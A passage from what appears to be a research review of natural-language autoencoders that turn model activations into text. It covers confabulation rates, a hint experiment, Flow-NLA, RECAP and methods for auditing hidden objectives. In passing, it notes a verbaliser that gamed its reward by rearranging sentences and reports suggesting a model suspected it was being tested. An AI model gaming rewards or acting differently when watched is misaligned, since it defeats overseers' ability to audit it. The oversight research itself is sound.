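An auditor needs to know whether a description helps to tell a true account of a model from an equally plausible false one. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as one saying that the user asks about trademark compliance. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model read the NLA's description of one activation and picked the account that fitted it best.

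Even without a description, a judge may notice that the rivals share some oddity that the true account lacks. To measure this, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from other conversations, and used the result as a floor:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The score is the share of rival accounts that rank below the true one. Qwen scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. Gemma's gain was about 25%. A judge that read the transcript instead gained between 92% and 100%.

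The descriptions did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. Nearly all the methods that used Qwen's activations or descriptions then gained 58% to 74%. So a reader can usually tell from an NLA's description which conversation it belongs to, but can rarely tell whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. This difference is what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, although it concerns claims about the text, not about what a state does.

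The comparison with the transcript is somewhat unfair. Rivals were kept only if another model rejected them after reading the transcript, so a judge with the transcript was almost bound to succeed. Each activation also came from a single token near the end of the model's reply, and the details may have been lost before the verbaliser received it. A linear probe on the activations gained only 17%, and the gain was no longer significant once Denamganaï had paraphrased the true accounts.

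Other ways of turning the activation into text did no better. The judge gained at most 7% from the logit lens's top tokens. It gained 19% from the answers of an activation oracle for Gemma, although the oracle was given only the prompt "Describe this text.", which was not one of its training questions.

Denamganaï also used the reconstructors as judges, by comparing the vector for each account with the vector for the description. When given Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor picked the true account about as well as Qwen's own did, so private codes do not explain why those descriptions helped so little. The results for Gemma's descriptions were mixed. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's on the original accounts but 18 points less on the paraphrased ones.

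### A hint that the descriptions never mention

An auditor could answer all of those questions by reading the conversation, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore added one that the transcript does not settle: whether a hint caused Qwen's answer. The hints were of the kind that Chen and colleagues had given to reasoning models. Suppose Qwen answers B to a multiple-choice question when it has no hint. If it switches to D because the prompt says a professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor favours B and Qwen still answers B, the hint changed nothing. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the answer it recommends, so only the run without a hint distinguishes them.

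A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the two cases fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. Judges that read them gained at most 8%.

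The probe may have scored well partly by picking up signs that the option a hint pointed to was wrong. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas the others usually pointed to a right one, so anyone who knew the answers could have scored 0.82 on one set of questions without any information about the model. Questions that Qwen would have got wrong anyway are better evidence, because this shortcut doesn't work on them. The probe scored 0.84 on those from the same set, but there were so few that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.96.

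The activation therefore seems to contain information missing from the NLA's description, at least at this token. Nobody checked whether descriptions at other tokens mention the hint. The result agrees with Bazzani and Mossing's finding that NLAs improve little on a similar hint test during training.

NLAs do better at naming an intermediate step in a calculation or a chain of facts. *WorkspaceBench* (Blank, Bhatia, Ong and Nanda, 2026), which Denamganaï discusses, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B. For example, to give the chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26, the model has to go from the number to "iron" and then to "Fe". The benchmark uses only questions that the model usually answers correctly without written reasoning, and where neither the prompt nor the model's continuation names the intermediate step.

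The NLAs' descriptions included much of this hidden content. However, nearly all of them also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, and Blank and colleagues concluded that claims nobody can check also deserve little confidence. Denamganaï replies that a description with false claims can still help a reader choose between accounts if its true claims are the ones that distinguish those accounts. Success on the benchmark is also weak evidence that an NLA read the step from the activation, because a language model given only the prompt did well too.

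### Does training make confabulation worse?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as reconstructions improved, the descriptions contained a higher proportion of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. They repeated the standard NLA training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, then used a judge model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had found a roughly flat rate of false claims.

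Lek and colleagues summarise the trend with an index that weights unsupported claims and writing defects equally. The index correlates with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Anthropic's researchers also found that the writing got worse, so that part of the trend is not in dispute. Unsupported claims increased less, by at most 11 percentage points.

The two teams studied different models, used different judges and counted different things. Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the source text neither stated nor implied it, even if it was not demonstrably false. Their judge saw only the text before the activation, so a correct claim about what the model was going to write next could count against the NLA. Zhang and Turner, also using Qwen2.5-7B, observed a fall in plausible claims, which is closer to the rising trend. Confabulation may grow in smaller models and stay flat in larger ones,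 but nobody has applied the same measure to both. Neither team found that better reconstruction makes confabulation rarer.

By the same measure, the source text contradicted or did not support most claims from the NLAs that Anthropic released: 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still very informative as a whole. A judge that read only the descriptions classified the source texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time.

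### Rewarding descriptions that rule things out

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and a description correctly says that the activation is horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor guesses $(1, 0)$, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description is true and informative, but it earns no reward on average because it doesn't reduce the expected error.

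In general, if the activation $H$ and the guess both have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mathbb{E}[H \mid z]\|$$

This depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description. Any information that leaves the mean unchanged goes unrewarded.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are equally close to it, and the word "horizontal" in the description identifies $(1, 0)$ as the original. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, summed over many noise levels from almost no noise to almost pure noise.

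The table compares Anthropic's released NLAs with the repeated standard training and Flow-NLA. The last column is the judge's accuracy at classifying the source text from the description.

| Model | Training | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| | Standard, repeated | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
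| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
| | Standard, repeated | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard, repeated | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than standard training on all three models and was about as informative, although it was four points worse at conveying how Apertus would respond to a request. Most of its claims were still unsupported, and it is unclear why the method helps. The example with four directions shows how a true statement can go unrewarded, but not why a false one would appear. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favours any text that predicts the activation, whether or not it is true, and that they cannot attribute the whole improvement to the reward because of differences in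 how they ran the models.

### Training the target model instead

Dingeto first tried to improve the verbaliser by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The verbaliser learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. Dingeto then tried training the target model to move its activations towards their reconstructions, which erased content that probes could previously read.

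What worked was training the target model to keep chosen information readable. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors that must read this information from an activation while the model learns to predict text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the second task counts. The predictors' targets come from the training text, not the model's own descriptions, so the model cannot satisfy them with a private code. In the template stories, NLAs trained on these models almost always stated the chosen facts correctly, and no codes appeared. The models still predicted text almost as well.

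The results were more limited on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a record of which ones had occurred recently. When an NLA for this model named one of the words, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an NLA for an ordinary version of the model. Newly trained probes were much more reliable, ranking the NLA's true claims above its false ones 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary version.

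Dingeto also tested the probes after replacing true words in the descriptions with the false ones that lowered the reconstruction score least. This avoided about 87% of the drop that a random false word would have caused, so the score showed very little sign of the errors. Probes on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones 95% of the time, while those on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

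RECAP protects only what its developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probes did no better than probes on an ordinary model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The method also shows only what a model stores. When Dingeto altered the stored information, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a correct description of that information may explain little about why the model acts as it does.

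### Checking a claim from outside

Anthropic's researchers recommend reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other means. In their case studies, for instance, they searched the training data for the cause of Claude's replies in Russian. Šekrst and Geld agree with the advice but think it is "sound exactly where it is least needed", because steering or training data can often confirm a claim about ordinary behaviour, but there is no known answer for a production model against which to check a claim about a hidden objective or strategic deception.

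They raise the same objection to reports from Claude Opus 4.6's NLA that the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's checks on these reports show that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use. This could be a belief about being tested, but a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would probably differ in the same way.

In some cases, researchers can know the right answer because they caused the internal state themselves. The experiment with hints does this, because a second run without the hint shows what caused the answer. Denamganaï also suggests steering a model towards one of two personas while keeping the transcript identical. A judge that sees only the transcript could then only guess, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the activations. Neither approach covers a plan that a model has formed by itself.

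Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to check individual claims. The researcher edits only the clause about what a state does, then rebuilds the activation from each version of the description. If the two vectors are the same, the score does not support the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Steering this way changed Claude's rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but it worked only about half the time, so a failed attempt would not show that a clause is false.

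They would also have NLA descriptions list what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. The descriptions would come with the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they can't. They consider this enough for exploratory work, but they would require a claim about a state's purpose to pass a test on the model itself before it enters the record of a safety audit.
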